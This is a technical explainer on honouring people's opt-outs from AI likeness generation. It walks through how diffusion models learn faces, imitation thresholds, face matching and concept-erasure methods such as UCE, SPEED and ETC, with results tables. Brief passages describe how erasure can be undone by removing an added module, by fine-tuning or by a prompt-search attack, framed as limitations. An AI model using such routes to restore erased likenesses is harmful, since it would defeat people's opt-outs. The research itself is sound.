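# Honouring likeness opt-outs for millions of people in generative AI models

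## How a model depicts a particular person, and what an opt-out asks of it

Generative AI models produce pictures, video and speech from a short written request, and many can produce a convincing likeness of a real person. A likeness opt-out is a person's request that AI systems not generate their recognisable face, body or voice. The best-known cases of AI imitation involve celebrities. In April 2023 people played a song called "Heart on My Sleeve" more than fifteen million times on social media. Its vocals were AI imitations of the musicians Drake and The Weeknd, neither of whom had known about the song until it came out. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) opens with that episode but recommends a federal law covering every individual, because a realistic fake can harm anyone.

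To keep ten film stars out of its pictures, a company can list their names and check the results by hand. Nobody can do that for ten million people, most of whom share a name with somebody else. Whether the tools that work for ten people could work for ten million depends on how a model produces a likeness, which researchers understand best for still images.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a developer collects an enormous number of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, adds random noise to each, and trains a neural network to estimate the noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. Write $x_t$ for a picture with an amount $t$ of noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, and $c$ for its caption. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$, the numbers that determine what the model does, so as to shrink

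$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

on average over the whole collection, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. Nothing in this recipe singles out people. A face that turns up again and again under the same name is a regularity that helps to lower the error, just as the shape of the Eiffel Tower is.

To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise, runs the network to estimate that noise, removes part of it and repeats. *i1* (2026), an open model, uses 250 of these steps in its standard tests and loses little quality at 20. Changing the starting noise changes the picture, so one prompt can yield any number of portraits.

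The words come in through a text encoder, a separate network that converts each word or word fragment of the prompt into a long list of numbers. Cross-attention layers then use those lists to steer the picture. At every step the half-finished picture is a grid of patches. Each patch produces a list of numbers called a query, and each word produces two, a key and a value. The layer compares a patch's query with every key, converts the results into shares that add up to one, and gives the patch a blend of the values in those proportions:

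$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the operation that produces the shares. With the prompt "Jodie Foster riding a bicycle", the patches where a face is forming draw heavily on "Jodie" and "Foster", whose values push them towards her features, while the patches below draw on "bicycle". This is a simplification, since each word's list also carries information about its neighbours. But it explains why many methods of concept erasure (changing a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen thing, here a person) alter the small part of the network that turns words into keys and values. Some newer models, such as Flux, put words and patches into one sequence and let each attend to all the others, so they have no separate cross-attention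 layer to edit.

### Three routes to a likeness

The most familiar way to get a model to depict a particular person is to prompt it with a name it learned in training. Researchers measure the likeness with a face embedding, a list of numbers that a face-recognition network computes from a photo so that two photos of the same person give similar lists. To compare two photos, they scale each list to length one, multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the products. The total, called the cosine similarity, is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated faces. For example, with lists of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

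*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four image models on the names of 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, ranging from household names to people whose pages almost nobody visits, and on a fictitious near-twin of each name ("Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster). The models tended to produce the real person's face for famous names. For obscure and fictitious names, they produced a plausible stranger who fit the sex or origins the name suggests. For the least famous tenth, a classifier did no better than chance at distinguishing images made from real names and images made from fictitious ones.

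The models also differed considerably. For the actress Casey Wilson, both versions of Stable Diffusion XL scored above 0.37 against her photo, while both versions of Flux scored below 0.07. Users have speculated that Flux's developer removed personal names from the training captions, but nobody has confirmed this.

A user can also supply a photo of the person, without giving a name. An editing model of the kind tested in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) takes a picture of a face and a written instruction, returns the altered picture, and can use its own output as the start of the next edit. Other systems build a new scene around the face. According to *Gen-AFFECT* (2025), one of them, IP-Adapter, computes an embedding of the supplied face and feeds it in through a second set of cross-attention layers, alongside the set that handles the words. Voice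 cloning from a short recording follows the same general plan. These reference-conditioned generators have a general ability to copy faces or voices and receive a particular person's likeness only when someone uses them, so their weights need not contain any trace of that person.

The remaining route is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. DreamBooth, a widely used method, ties a person's face to a new word using a handful of photos. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) tested it with four photos per person. People often store the result as a LoRA, a small add-on file that anyone with the base model can load, so one person's work can put a private individual's face into thousands of copies of a model.

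### How many photographs it takes

For the first route, the key number is how many pictures of a person the training data must contain before the model can draw them from their name. The cleanest test would be to train a series of models, each with more pictures of one person than the last. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this would cost about ten million dollars for someone with 100,000 available pictures, and looks for a substitute. The finished study, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), compares many people who already differ in how often they appear in the training data.

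The team chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and four models whose training collections are open to inspection. For each person, they searched the captions for the name, then removed pictures of other people using a face recogniser and up to ten reference photos. This filter matters because only about 60 per cent of the pictures whose caption mentioned a name showed that person. In the collection behind Stable Diffusion 1.1, the celebrities' counts ranged from zero to 362,388, for Donald Trump. The team then generated 1,000 portraits of each person from five prompts and averaged their similarity to the ten closest training photos. Finally, they ranked people by count and used a change-detection algorithm to find the count at which similarity jumps, which they call the imitation threshold.

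| Model | Captioned pictures in training | Threshold, celebrities | Threshold, politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 |

Politicians probably need fewer pictures than celebrities for a model to depict them because more of their pictures show one person alone. Among people with under 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many solo shots as celebrities, and a solo shot makes clear which face goes with the name. Cacee Cobb has 706 pictures, well past the threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1, but she is alone in only six of them, and the model draws her poorly.

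Two checks support the method. Fifteen people who did not know the study's purpose rated generated portraits of 40 celebrities for likeness, and their ratings agreed with the threshold in 82.5 per cent of cases. The team also ran a small-scale approximation of the expensive experiment. They chose ten people who had become prominent after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned the model on between 50 and 800 pictures of them, mixed with 10,000 random pictures. At 250 pictures, the likeness reached the level typical of politicians above the threshold, compared with an estimate of 234 made without fine-tuning.

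I would still not rely on any single figure in the table. When the team recomputed the 399 on random subsets of the celebrities, it varied by about 85 either way. The 2024 version of the study, which scored likeness slightly differently, put Stable Diffusion 2.1's celebrity threshold at 527, 90 below the final value. The threshold also describes a group, so it cannot show at what count a particular person becomes recognisable.

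Repetition can also make up for a short supply of photos. The team that built *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), an open image model, added 170 everyday photos of a volunteer, fewer than any threshold in the table, to a training set of 12.6 million pictures. The volunteer was not a celebrity, so the face was new to the model. Recognisable features appeared after about 5,000 showings, and a full likeness after 8,000 to 9,000, or roughly fifty showings of each photo. Each photo had several captions, and half of all the captions were in Chinese and half in English. The team tested with Chinese prompts and estimates that a full likeness takes about 4,500 showings captioned in the language of the prompt.

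The models studied would have no usable likeness under the name of someone with a few dozen captioned photos online, so there would be nothing to erase. The evidence is less reassuring for someone who has posted several hundred photos of themselves, alone and by name, on a public page. The counts come from older models with open training data, and Verma and colleagues do not claim that they apply to other models. Most important, a low count does not prevent someone from producing a likeness by supplying a photo or by fine-tuning a model on four pictures.

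### Where an opt-out can act

There are four places to honour an opt-out. They differ in which ways of depicting a person they block, and in what happens once a developer releases open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify.

| Place | What it involves | Routes it can close | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removing the person's pictures, or the name from captions, before training | Learned name | Stays in force |
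| Weights | Erasing the person from the trained model | Learned name | Stays in force until someone retrains the model |
| Refusal by the service | Declining requests for the person | Learned name; also uploads and fine-tuning, if the service bars them | Anyone running a copy can leave it out |
| Matching against a list | Comparing uploads or finished pictures with stored faces | All three, for pictures that pass through the check | Anyone running a copy can leave it out; a website can still check what people post |

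Cleaning the training data is the most thorough of these options for a name the model has learned. The threshold research suggests that it need not remove every picture, since getting a person well below a few hundred may be enough. But finding the pictures means searching captions and comparing faces for every person on the list, and the cleaning helps only with models trained afterwards. Verma and colleagues priced a series of training runs at ten million dollars, or about $600,000 a run if the search halves the range each time. No developer will spend that on each new request, so requests would have to wait for the next model.

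Erasure avoids the wait and, like data cleaning, still works when the model file is copied. But edits for different people can interfere with one another, and later fine-tuning can restore the model's ability to depict an erased person.

Refusing requests takes almost no resources per person, but it usually relies on names, which can have several spellings or belong to several people. The actress Thandiwe Newton appears under that spelling in only 172 of Stable Diffusion 1.1's training images, yet the model draws her well because another 12,177 use the spelling "Thandie". The text encoder gives the two spellings nearly identical lists of numbers, with a similarity of 0.96, so a filter that blocked only one spelling would still let users generate much the same face with the other. Alper and colleagues point out that Michael Jordan is the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine-learning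 researcher. If only one of them opts out, a list of names cannot determine which one a prompt refers to.

Removing a person from the training data or erasing their name from a model does not stop the model from depicting them from a photo that a user uploads. A service can refuse all uploaded faces, or it can compare each one with the faces of people who opted out. A downloaded model run at home may have neither check, which leaves publication of the picture as the point where the opt-out can be enforced. The U.S. Copyright Office likewise proposed liability for distributing an unauthorised replica, but not for merely creating one.

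### Matching a face against a list

For each person who opted out, a matcher stores a face embedding, called a template. It then computes the similarity between a new face and the template, and the two count as a match if the similarity exceeds a chosen cut-off. Verma and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.46 to decide whether two photos showed the same person.

Suppose Anna opts out and the matcher holds one template of her. It scores a clear photo of Anna at 0.62, a photo of her in sunglasses and bad light at 0.41, and a photo of her cousin at 0.49. With a cut-off of 0.46, the matcher blocks the clear photo, misses the one in sunglasses (a false non-match) and blocks the cousin's photo (a false match). Raising the cut-off to 0.55 lets the cousin's photo through but still misses Anna in sunglasses. Lowering it to 0.40 blocks both photos of Anna but also her cousin's. No cut-off gets all three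 right, so whoever runs the matcher has to choose which mistake to make more often.

The false match rate is the chance that a matcher wrongly identifies two different people as the same person. In one-to-one matching, a user claims to be Anna and the system compares the face only with her template, so there is one chance of a false match. An opt-out list requires one-to-many matching, which searches everyone enrolled, and each person added creates another chance of a false match.

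Generated faces make it harder to choose a similarity cut-off. In the fine-tuning test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the likenesses that counted as successful imitations had an average similarity score of 0.26, below the 0.46 cut-off used for real photos. Individual scores vary widely, but many of those pictures must have scored below the cut-off, so a matcher tuned to photographs would have missed them. The errors also vary by race. When Alper and colleagues compared embedding scores with human judgements of likeness, the correlation was 0.74 for White faces, 0.44 for Black faces and 0.36 for Asian faces.

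### From ten people to ten million

When ten famous people opt out, an engineer can look up every alias, check every erasure by eye and discuss any false alarm with the person concerned. Their names and faces are already public, so the opt-out list reveals little.

Honouring opt-outs for ten million ordinary people would require several things at once. Developers would need to identify which of them their model can draw from a name, since most will need no edit. The edits for the rest would have to avoid interfering with each other or changing how the model depicts anyone else, and they would have to survive fine-tuning by strangers. For uploaded photos, a matcher would have to search millions of face templates without constantly blocking people who never opted out, and still catch generated faces that score low. Somebody would also have to store a registry of names, faces and choices for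 people who asked to be left alone. A service that depicts real people only with their agreement could use a shorter list, of those who agreed, but it would still have to work out whether a face belongs to a real person and whether that person is on the list.

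## Erasing people in batches: from 100 celebrities to 2,000 concepts

Researchers can already make an image model stop drawing one famous person, and since 2024 they have tried to erase more names at once. MACE, which Shilin Lu and colleagues published that year, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by combining a direct edit of the weights with a small LoRA for each name. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased 1,000 artists' styles with a method called EMCID. Styles are easier to remove than most concepts. The team had to edit only four of the text encoder's twelve layers for styles, compared with eleven for other concepts. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, have since removed 2,072 concepts in one operation, including 949 celebrities, 693 artists' styles and 430 fictional characters.

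All these methods have to balance two goals, stopping the erased name from producing the person and keeping everything else unchanged. The simplest version of this problem has an exact solution, called a closed-form edit because a computer can calculate it directly, without further training.

### Calculating the edit

A cross-attention layer makes a word's key and value by multiplying the word's text embedding, the list of numbers from the text encoder, by a table of weights. Call the table $W$. A 2024 method called UCE (Unified Concept Editing) changes $W$ so that an erased name gets the output that its anchor, such as "a person", used to get. Write $c_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th name to erase, $a_i$ for the embedding of its anchor, $r_j$ for the embedding of the $j$-th name in the retain set, and $\Delta$ for the unknown change to $W$. The best $\Delta$ is the one that makes this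 total as small as possible:

$$L(\Delta)=\alpha\sum_i\lVert (W+\Delta)\,c_i-W a_i\rVert^2+\beta\sum_j\lVert \Delta\, r_j\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

The double bars mean "square every entry and add them up". The sum weighted by $\alpha$ measures how far each erased name's new output is from its anchor's old output. The sum weighted by $\beta$ measures how far the retained names' outputs have moved, since $(W+\Delta)r_j-Wr_j$ equals $\Delta r_j$. The $\lambda$ term keeps the overall change small. The developer chooses all three weights.

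To solve for $\Delta$, stack the erased names as the columns of a table $C$, their anchors as the columns of $A$ and the retained names as the columns of $R$. The total is a quadratic function of $\Delta$, shaped like a bowl, so it has one lowest point, where its derivative is zero:

$$2\alpha\big((W+\Delta)C-WA\big)C^\top+2\beta\,\Delta RR^\top+2\lambda\Delta=0$$

Here $\top$ means swapping rows and columns. Halving everything and moving the terms without $\Delta$ to the right gives

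$$\Delta\,\big(\alpha CC^\top+\beta RR^\top+\lambda I\big)=\alpha W(A-C)C^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity table, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The last step is to multiply both sides by the inverse of the bracket:

$$\Delta=\alpha W(A-C)C^\top\big(\alpha CC^\top+\beta RR^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for UCE. The factor $A-C$ contains the change from each name to its anchor, and the inverse determines how much of that change the edit makes.

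An example with embeddings of two numbers shows the formula at work. Let $W$ be the identity, so that each output equals its embedding, and set $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0$. Anna wants to be erased, and her name has the embedding (1, 0). The anchor "a person" is (0.6, 0.8). Carla is on the retain list at (0, 1). Then $CC^\top$ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, $RR^\top$ has a 1 in its bottom right corner, and the bracket is the identity. The change is

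$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}-0.4\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.4&0\\0.8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Anna's output becomes (0.6, 0.8), which is the anchor, and Carla's stays at (0, 1). Ben, whose name has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), is on neither list, but his output still moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.48, 1.24), a shift 80 per cent as large as Anna's.

Suppose the developer notices and adds Ben to the retain list. The bracket is now

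$$\begin{pmatrix}1.64&0.48\\0.48&1.36\end{pmatrix},\quad\text{with inverse}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.68&-0.24\\-0.24&0.82\end{pmatrix}$$

and the solution is a compromise that satisfies nobody. Anna's output travels only 68 per cent of the way to the anchor, Ben's still shifts by 40 per cent of that distance, and Carla's, which had been safe, shifts by 24 per cent in the opposite direction. Two coordinates cannot meet three independent demands. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 coordinates per embedding, so the squeeze comes later, but it does come.

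### A hundred celebrities in five seconds

SPEED allows only changes for which $\Delta r_j=0$ for every retained name. The directions in which such a change can act form the null space of the retain set. With Carla alone on the list, any change that depends only on the first coordinate qualifies, including the edit that erased Anna. Once Ben is added, the two retained embeddings span the whole plane, so any edit would alter the output for at least one of them. In general, the number of free directions is the number of coordinates in an embedding minus the number of independent directions in the retain set. A list of 768 names with independent embeddings would leave Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no free directions.

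Li and colleagues therefore shorten the retain set. They calculate a trial edit that ignores it, measure how much the edit changes the output for each retained name, and drop the names whose outputs change less than average. They then add slightly altered copies of the remaining names, so that the protection also covers similar inputs. They also keep the outputs unchanged for the marker that starts every prompt and for the empty prompt, because every picture depends on both. They change only the tables that produce values, since keys mostly govern layout.

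To test the result, the team erased 10, 50 and then 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and chose 100 others to retain. They generated 500 pictures of the erased celebrities and 500 of the retained ones, with prompts such as "a sketch of [name]", and ran them through the GIPHY celebrity detector, an open-source tool that identifies famous faces. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the detector's top match was the person named in the prompt.

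| Method | Erased names recognised (100 erased) | Retained names recognised (10 erased) | Retained names recognised (50 erased) | Retained names recognised (100 erased) | Seconds to erase 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.2 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | – |
| UCE | 0.0 | 71.2 | 31.9 | 20.9 | 2.1 |
| MACE | 4.8 | 87.7 | 84.3 | 80.2 | 1,736 |
| SPEED | 5.9 | 89.1 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 5.0 |

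UCE erases all 100 people but also ruins most of the people it was meant to keep. MACE and SPEED both erase well, but SPEED preserves more of the other people than MACE does and is much faster.

These are the inventors' own measurements, and rivals have got worse results from SPEED. When Seo and colleagues erased 50 celebrities with each method, MACE's retained accuracy was 84.6 per cent, almost exactly what Li and colleagues had found, but SPEED's was 73.8 per cent, compared with 88.5 in Li and colleagues' test. Seo and colleagues use a slightly different scoring rule, counting a retained celebrity only if the detector is at least 90 per cent confident, but that can hardly explain the gap because MACE's score barely changed. More likely, SPEED is sensitive to its settings or to the exact retain list.

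How well a method erases also depends on what it erases. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, built another closed-form method, ScaPre, and tested it on 50 everyday objects such as violins and school buses. ScaPre weakens the edit in directions where many of the erased concepts overlap. It also scores each row of $W$ by how well its output distinguishes the erased concepts from neutral text, and steers the edit towards the rows that do this best. The edit took 120 seconds. An image classifier's accuracy on the erased objects fell from 87.7 to 3.9 per cent, with a moderate loss in how well ordinary pictures matched their captions. MACE, which had removed 95 per cent of its celebrities, left the objects almost intact, with accuracy at 78.9 per cent. ScaPre's other large test used 50 artists' styles. Deng and colleagues did not test it on faces, so their paper does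 not show how it would treat a list of people.

### How ETC erases 2,072 concepts

Seo and colleagues call their method ETC, after the paper's title. Unlike the closed-form edits, it represents each name as a cloud of points, where the formula above uses a single list of numbers. It also maps each name to a blend of other people instead of to "a person". Finally, it puts the edit into a small added network, which can make nonlinear changes that a single table of weights cannot.

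The cloud is necessary because the text encoder gives the same name slightly different embeddings in different sentences. For each name, the team filled in 2,582 sentence templates, such as one about a person lighting a small fire on a snowy path, and collected the resulting embeddings. They compressed each embedding to 32 numbers, keeping the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and fitted a statistical distribution to them:

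$$P(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\pi_i\;t(z\mid\mu_i,\Sigma_i,\nu)$$

The formula gives the probability density at $z$, a compressed embedding. The distribution is a mixture of four clusters. For cluster $i$, $\pi_i$ is its share of the mixture, $\mu_i$ its centre and $\Sigma_i$ its spread and orientation. The letter $t$ stands for Student's t-distribution, which resembles the bell curve but puts more probability far from the centre. The number $\nu$, which Seo and colleagues set to 2, controls how much more.

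The heavy tails matter because ETC has no retain list. It treats the inner part of the cloud, which held 80 per cent of the probability in the largest test, as the person to erase, and preserves points from the outskirts. That works only if the outskirts no longer depict the person. When the team fitted an ordinary bell-curve mixture to Emma Watson's name and generated pictures from its improbable regions, the pictures still clearly showed her. With the t-distribution, the likeness faded as the probability fell. In a test that erased 50 celebrities, they were still recognisable in 9 per cent of pictures with the bell-curve version and 0.24 per cent with the t-distribution.

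Next comes the transport step, which works out where to send the inner part. For each target, a program looks through a pool of other names for the one most similar to the target among those whose similarity is 0.3 or less. It then adds that name's two nearest neighbours and merges the three clouds into one. Seo and colleagues illustrate this with Chris Evans, whom they send to a blend of Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth. The move has the form

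$$T(z)=Az+b$$

after a change of coordinates, where the table $A$ stretches and rotates the cloud and the list $b$ shifts it. (This $A$ has nothing to do with the table of anchors above.) In one dimension, a cloud centred on 2 with a spread of 1 becomes one centred on 5 with a spread of 0.5 under $T(z)=0.5z+4$. Among all such moves, the program looks for the one that brings the target's cloud closest to the merged cloud, measured by the least squared distance over which one would have to carry the points of one cloud to turn it into the other.

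A move this simple cannot split one cloud into three, so it lands in the middle, and the model draws a man who resembles none of the three actors. A more flexible transport did split the cloud, but it produced recognisable pictures of Cruise, DiCaprio and Hemsworth, so it would have replaced one real person's likeness with another's. Blends also preserve the model's ability to draw other people better than the usual generic anchor does. When all 50 erased celebrities were mapped to blends, 89.4 per cent of pictures of retained celebrities stayed recognisable, compared with 86.5 per cent when they were mapped to "a person".

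The program then trains the added network, a mixture of experts. It sits between the text encoder and the layer that feeds text into the image model, and it adds a correction $E(f)$ to each embedding $f$. In the largest test it contains 16 small networks, the experts, and a router that picks 12 of them for each embedding. Training makes this total small:

$$\lVert W(f_t+E(f_t))-Wf_m\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W(f_k+E(f_k))-Wf_k\rVert^2$$

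Here $f_t$ is a point inside a target's cloud, $f_m$ is the point the transport step sends it to, $f_k$ is a point to keep, and $W$ is the layer that receives the text. These are the same two requirements as in the closed-form edit, but $E$ need not be linear, so it can move Anna the whole way and leave Ben where he is. On 50 celebrities, a linear version of the module left 7.9 per cent of erased pictures recognisable, while a single non-linear network of the same size left 0.5 per cent and the mixture of experts left 0.24 per cent. Most of the gain came from non-linearity, though the experts may matter more on longer lists.

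Once the weights are public, anyone can delete an added module and get the original model back. Seo and colleagues therefore damage the layer it feeds. They add random noise to $W$, concentrated in the directions that the erased names use, until the model produces garbage. They then train the module a second time so that it cancels the damage as well as moving the names, which means that deleting it leaves only the damaged layer. In the 50-celebrity test, the detector recognised 89.4 per cent of the retained celebrities with the module in place and 7.2 per cent without it.

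This protection works only if nobody has a clean copy of the layer. Stable Diffusion 1.4's original weights are public, so anyone can restore the old layer or simply use the old model. The protection is more useful for a new model released only after erasure. Even so, in the team's tests, an attack that searches for prompts with full access to the weights revived the erased material 52.8 per cent of the time. The team did not test whether the erasure survives further training.

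### Results and cost of the largest test

Seo and colleagues relied mainly on human judgments to evaluate the list of 2,072 concepts. Each of 203 volunteers saw 40 pairs of pictures, one from the original model and one from an edited model, and answered two questions: whether the named person, style or character was still there, and whether the image quality had held up. SAFREE is a filter that works during image generation and leaves the weights unchanged, and CPE is an earlier method that attaches a separate module for every concept. These are the percentages of "yes" answers for celebrities.

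| Method | Erased people still there | Quality, erased people | Retained people still there | Quality, retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 87.9 | 87.4 | 90.1 | 87.9 |
| SPEED | 21.6 | 64.7 | 21.7 | 60.2 |
| MACE | 39.6 | 61.3 | 46.8 | 70.1 |
| CPE | 16.4 | 43.6 | 54.4 | 66.7 |
| ETC | 9.9 | 89.5 | 68.8 | 93.6 |

SAFREE barely changed the pictures, yet volunteers still answered "no" for one in ten retained people, so the practical ceiling is about 90 per cent. ETC's 68.8 per cent looks better against that than against 100, but it still means that roughly a fifth of the people who had not opted out lost their likeness, or enough of it for a stranger to say so. Qwen2.5-VL, an AI model that answers questions about images, recognised 96 per cent of retained people and 15 per cent of erased ones in the same pictures. The volunteers and the model differ by 27 points on the retained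 people, so neither figure is reliable to the nearest ten points.

so neither figure deserves trust to the nearest ten points.

The volunteers also judged only a sample of the pictures. Their 8,120 answers are spread across six methods, three kinds of concept, and both erased and retained names. That leaves about 225 answers for ETC's pictures of erased celebrities, enough to cover at most a quarter of the 949 erased people.

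After the erasure, ETC's pictures still matched 30,000 ordinary captions almost as closely as the original model's did (a score of 31.28 against 31.34), while MACE's score fell to 18.24 after erasing the same list. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model without separate cross-attention layers, the team erased 515 concepts, including 250 celebrities. Volunteers still saw the erased celebrity in 23 per cent of pictures, more than twice the rate on the older model, where the list was much longer.

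Erasing 2,072 concepts with ETC on one A6000 graphics card took 5.58 hours of data preparation and 2.76 hours of training. The paper gives a total of 7.37 hours, but the parts add up to 8.34, or about 14 seconds per concept. By the team's measurements, MACE took 81 hours on the same list and CPE took 242. ETC's module has 75 million weights, or about 36,000 per concept, and is 7.6 per cent of the size of the original model. It runs once per picture and raises the time per picture to 6.2 seconds, from 5.6 for a MACE-edited model.

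### A million names

At SPEED's rate of 100 names in five seconds, a million names would take 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. Even that is probably too high, because most of the five seconds is fixed. Going from 10 names to 100 added only 1.2 seconds. Each name adds one small term to $CC^\top$, and the matrix to invert stays 768 by 768 however long the list is. Slower methods would be feasible too. EMCID spends 92 seconds on each concept before a joint edit that takes seconds, so a million names would take almost three years on one graphics card. But the names are independent at that first stage, so a thousand cards would finish in about a day.

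The weights have room for only a limited number of exact edits. Suppose a developer erases 768 names exactly, all to the anchor "a person", and no name's embedding is a linear combination of the others. The embedding of any other word is then a linear combination of those 768. Because the layer is linear, the word's output must be the same combination of their outputs, which are now all identical. "Bicycle" and "Eiffel Tower" would therefore also get the output for "a person", only stronger or weaker. In practice, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ limit the edit to prevent this collapse, but some erased names stay recognisable as a result. Li and colleagues warn that going far beyond 100 concepts may need additional mechanisms.

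A non-linear module does not have this limit, but nobody has tried one on more than 2,072 concepts. At 36,000 weights per concept, a module for a million names would be about 37 times the size of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figure might be much lower, since ETC's module for 50 celebrities used 110,000 weights per name and longer lists share capacity better. It might also be higher, if a million clouds of names overlap so much that the module needs finer boundaries. Adding names as requests arrive also causes damage that builds up with each edit, which a single joint edit avoids.

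### Checking that a person is gone

Researchers usually condense the two accuracies into one score, their harmonic mean. If $e$ is the share of pictures of erased people that the detector still recognises and $r$ the share for retained people, then

$$H=\frac{2}{(1-e)^{-1}+r^{-1}}$$

The score is high only when both goals succeed. UCE's edit of 100 celebrities erased them perfectly ($e=0$) but scored only 0.35 because $r=0.209$.

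Both accuracies come from a detector that recognises 2,306 people, all of them famous. Li and colleagues also restricted their test to celebrities whose generated portraits it recognises with exceptional accuracy. This is a sensible way to get clean measurements, but it selects the people whom the model generates best and who least resemble the typical person on an opt-out list. Their 100 retained celebrities are also the same 100 that the method was instructed to protect. The retained accuracy of 85.5 per cent therefore measures how well SPEED protects the people on its retain list, and Ben in the example above was harmed because he was not on that list. ETC's test is fairer here because it uses no retain list.

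An average over 100 celebrities also doesn't show that the erasure worked for any one of them. The test with 100 erased names used five generated pictures per person. Even if 45 per cent of the model's pictures of someone still showed her, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of those five did. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 pictures, none of which show her. At 6.2 seconds a picture, that is half an hour per person. For a million people it is about 59 years on one GPU, or three weeks on a thousand. Checking the edit would take far longer than making it, and the check would have to be repeated after any later edit to the same weights.

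The detector cannot measure erasure for a private person. If Anna is not among its 2,306 names, it will always identify her portrait as somebody else, so her erasure would score as a perfect success even before anyone edited the model. Volunteers cannot judge it either, because they do not know what she looks like. Showing them the original model's picture beside the new one, as Seo and colleagues did, would reveal that the face had changed but not whether either face was hers.

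The remaining method is to compare generated portraits with real photos of Anna, as Verma and colleagues did for public figures. The cut-off for a match would have to be low enough to recognise generated faces, which would also cause more false alarms. The developer would also need the photos before erasing anything, to check whether the model can draw Anna at all. The model will be unable to draw most people on a long list, so the developer would have collected their photos only to learn that there was nothing to erase.

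## Erasing 100 celebrities one after another: how the edits interfere

A joint edit needs the whole list of names before it starts, but opt-outs arrive over time. A company that honours each request as it comes will therefore be editing weights it has already edited many times. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time, starting each edit from the previous edit's weights. Every edit mapped the celebrity's name to the same anchor, "person", and used the same list of 100 other celebrities to retain.

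After the hundredth edit, the team generated portraits of both groups and asked Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier version of the AI model that judged ETC's pictures, to name the person in each. They also generated 1,000 everyday scenes from the captions of MS-COCO, a standard photo collection, and scored them with CLIP and FID. The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its caption, so higher is better. FID measures how far the set of pictures is from the set the unedited model made for the same captions, so lower is better.

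The test covered eight methods. UCE and SPEED are the closed-form edits described earlier. RECE is also a closed-form edit, but after each edit it searches for other inputs that still produce the erased person and erases those too. ESD and ConAbl fine-tune the model for every name. CUIG-GradProj and Sculpting Memory are designed for requests that arrive in sequence. CEASE is Wu and colleagues' own method.

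| Method | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) | Everyday scenes, CLIP score | Everyday scenes, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0 | 70.6 | 26.52 | 0 |
| ESD | 23.0 | 12.9 | 21.96 | 61.5 |
| ConAbl | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.26 | 50.7 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.15 | 241.4 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.28 | 616.5 |
| CUIG-GradProj | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.15 | 303.9 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0 | 0.3 | 25.26 | 47.5 |
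| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 22.14 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 26.24 | 46.2 |

UCE and RECE erased all 100 celebrities, but they also erased everyone else. In the team's sample pictures, both models produced black frames or noise even for captions that mention no celebrity. Sculpting Memory kept scenes close to the originals and produced portraits that looked like photographs, but they showed the wrong people. ESD left the people who had opted out more recognisable than the people who had not.

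The zeros in the first column also overstate how well the methods worked. A prompt for Tom Cruise should now produce a generic person, but after 100 edits several of the older methods produced noise, in which no judge will recognise anyone.

Only SPEED and CEASE left a usable model. Recognition of the retained celebrities was 93 per cent of the unedited model's level with CEASE and 77 per cent with SPEED. The order of the names made little difference to CEASE, whose FID on the scenes averaged 46.3 over five random orders, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

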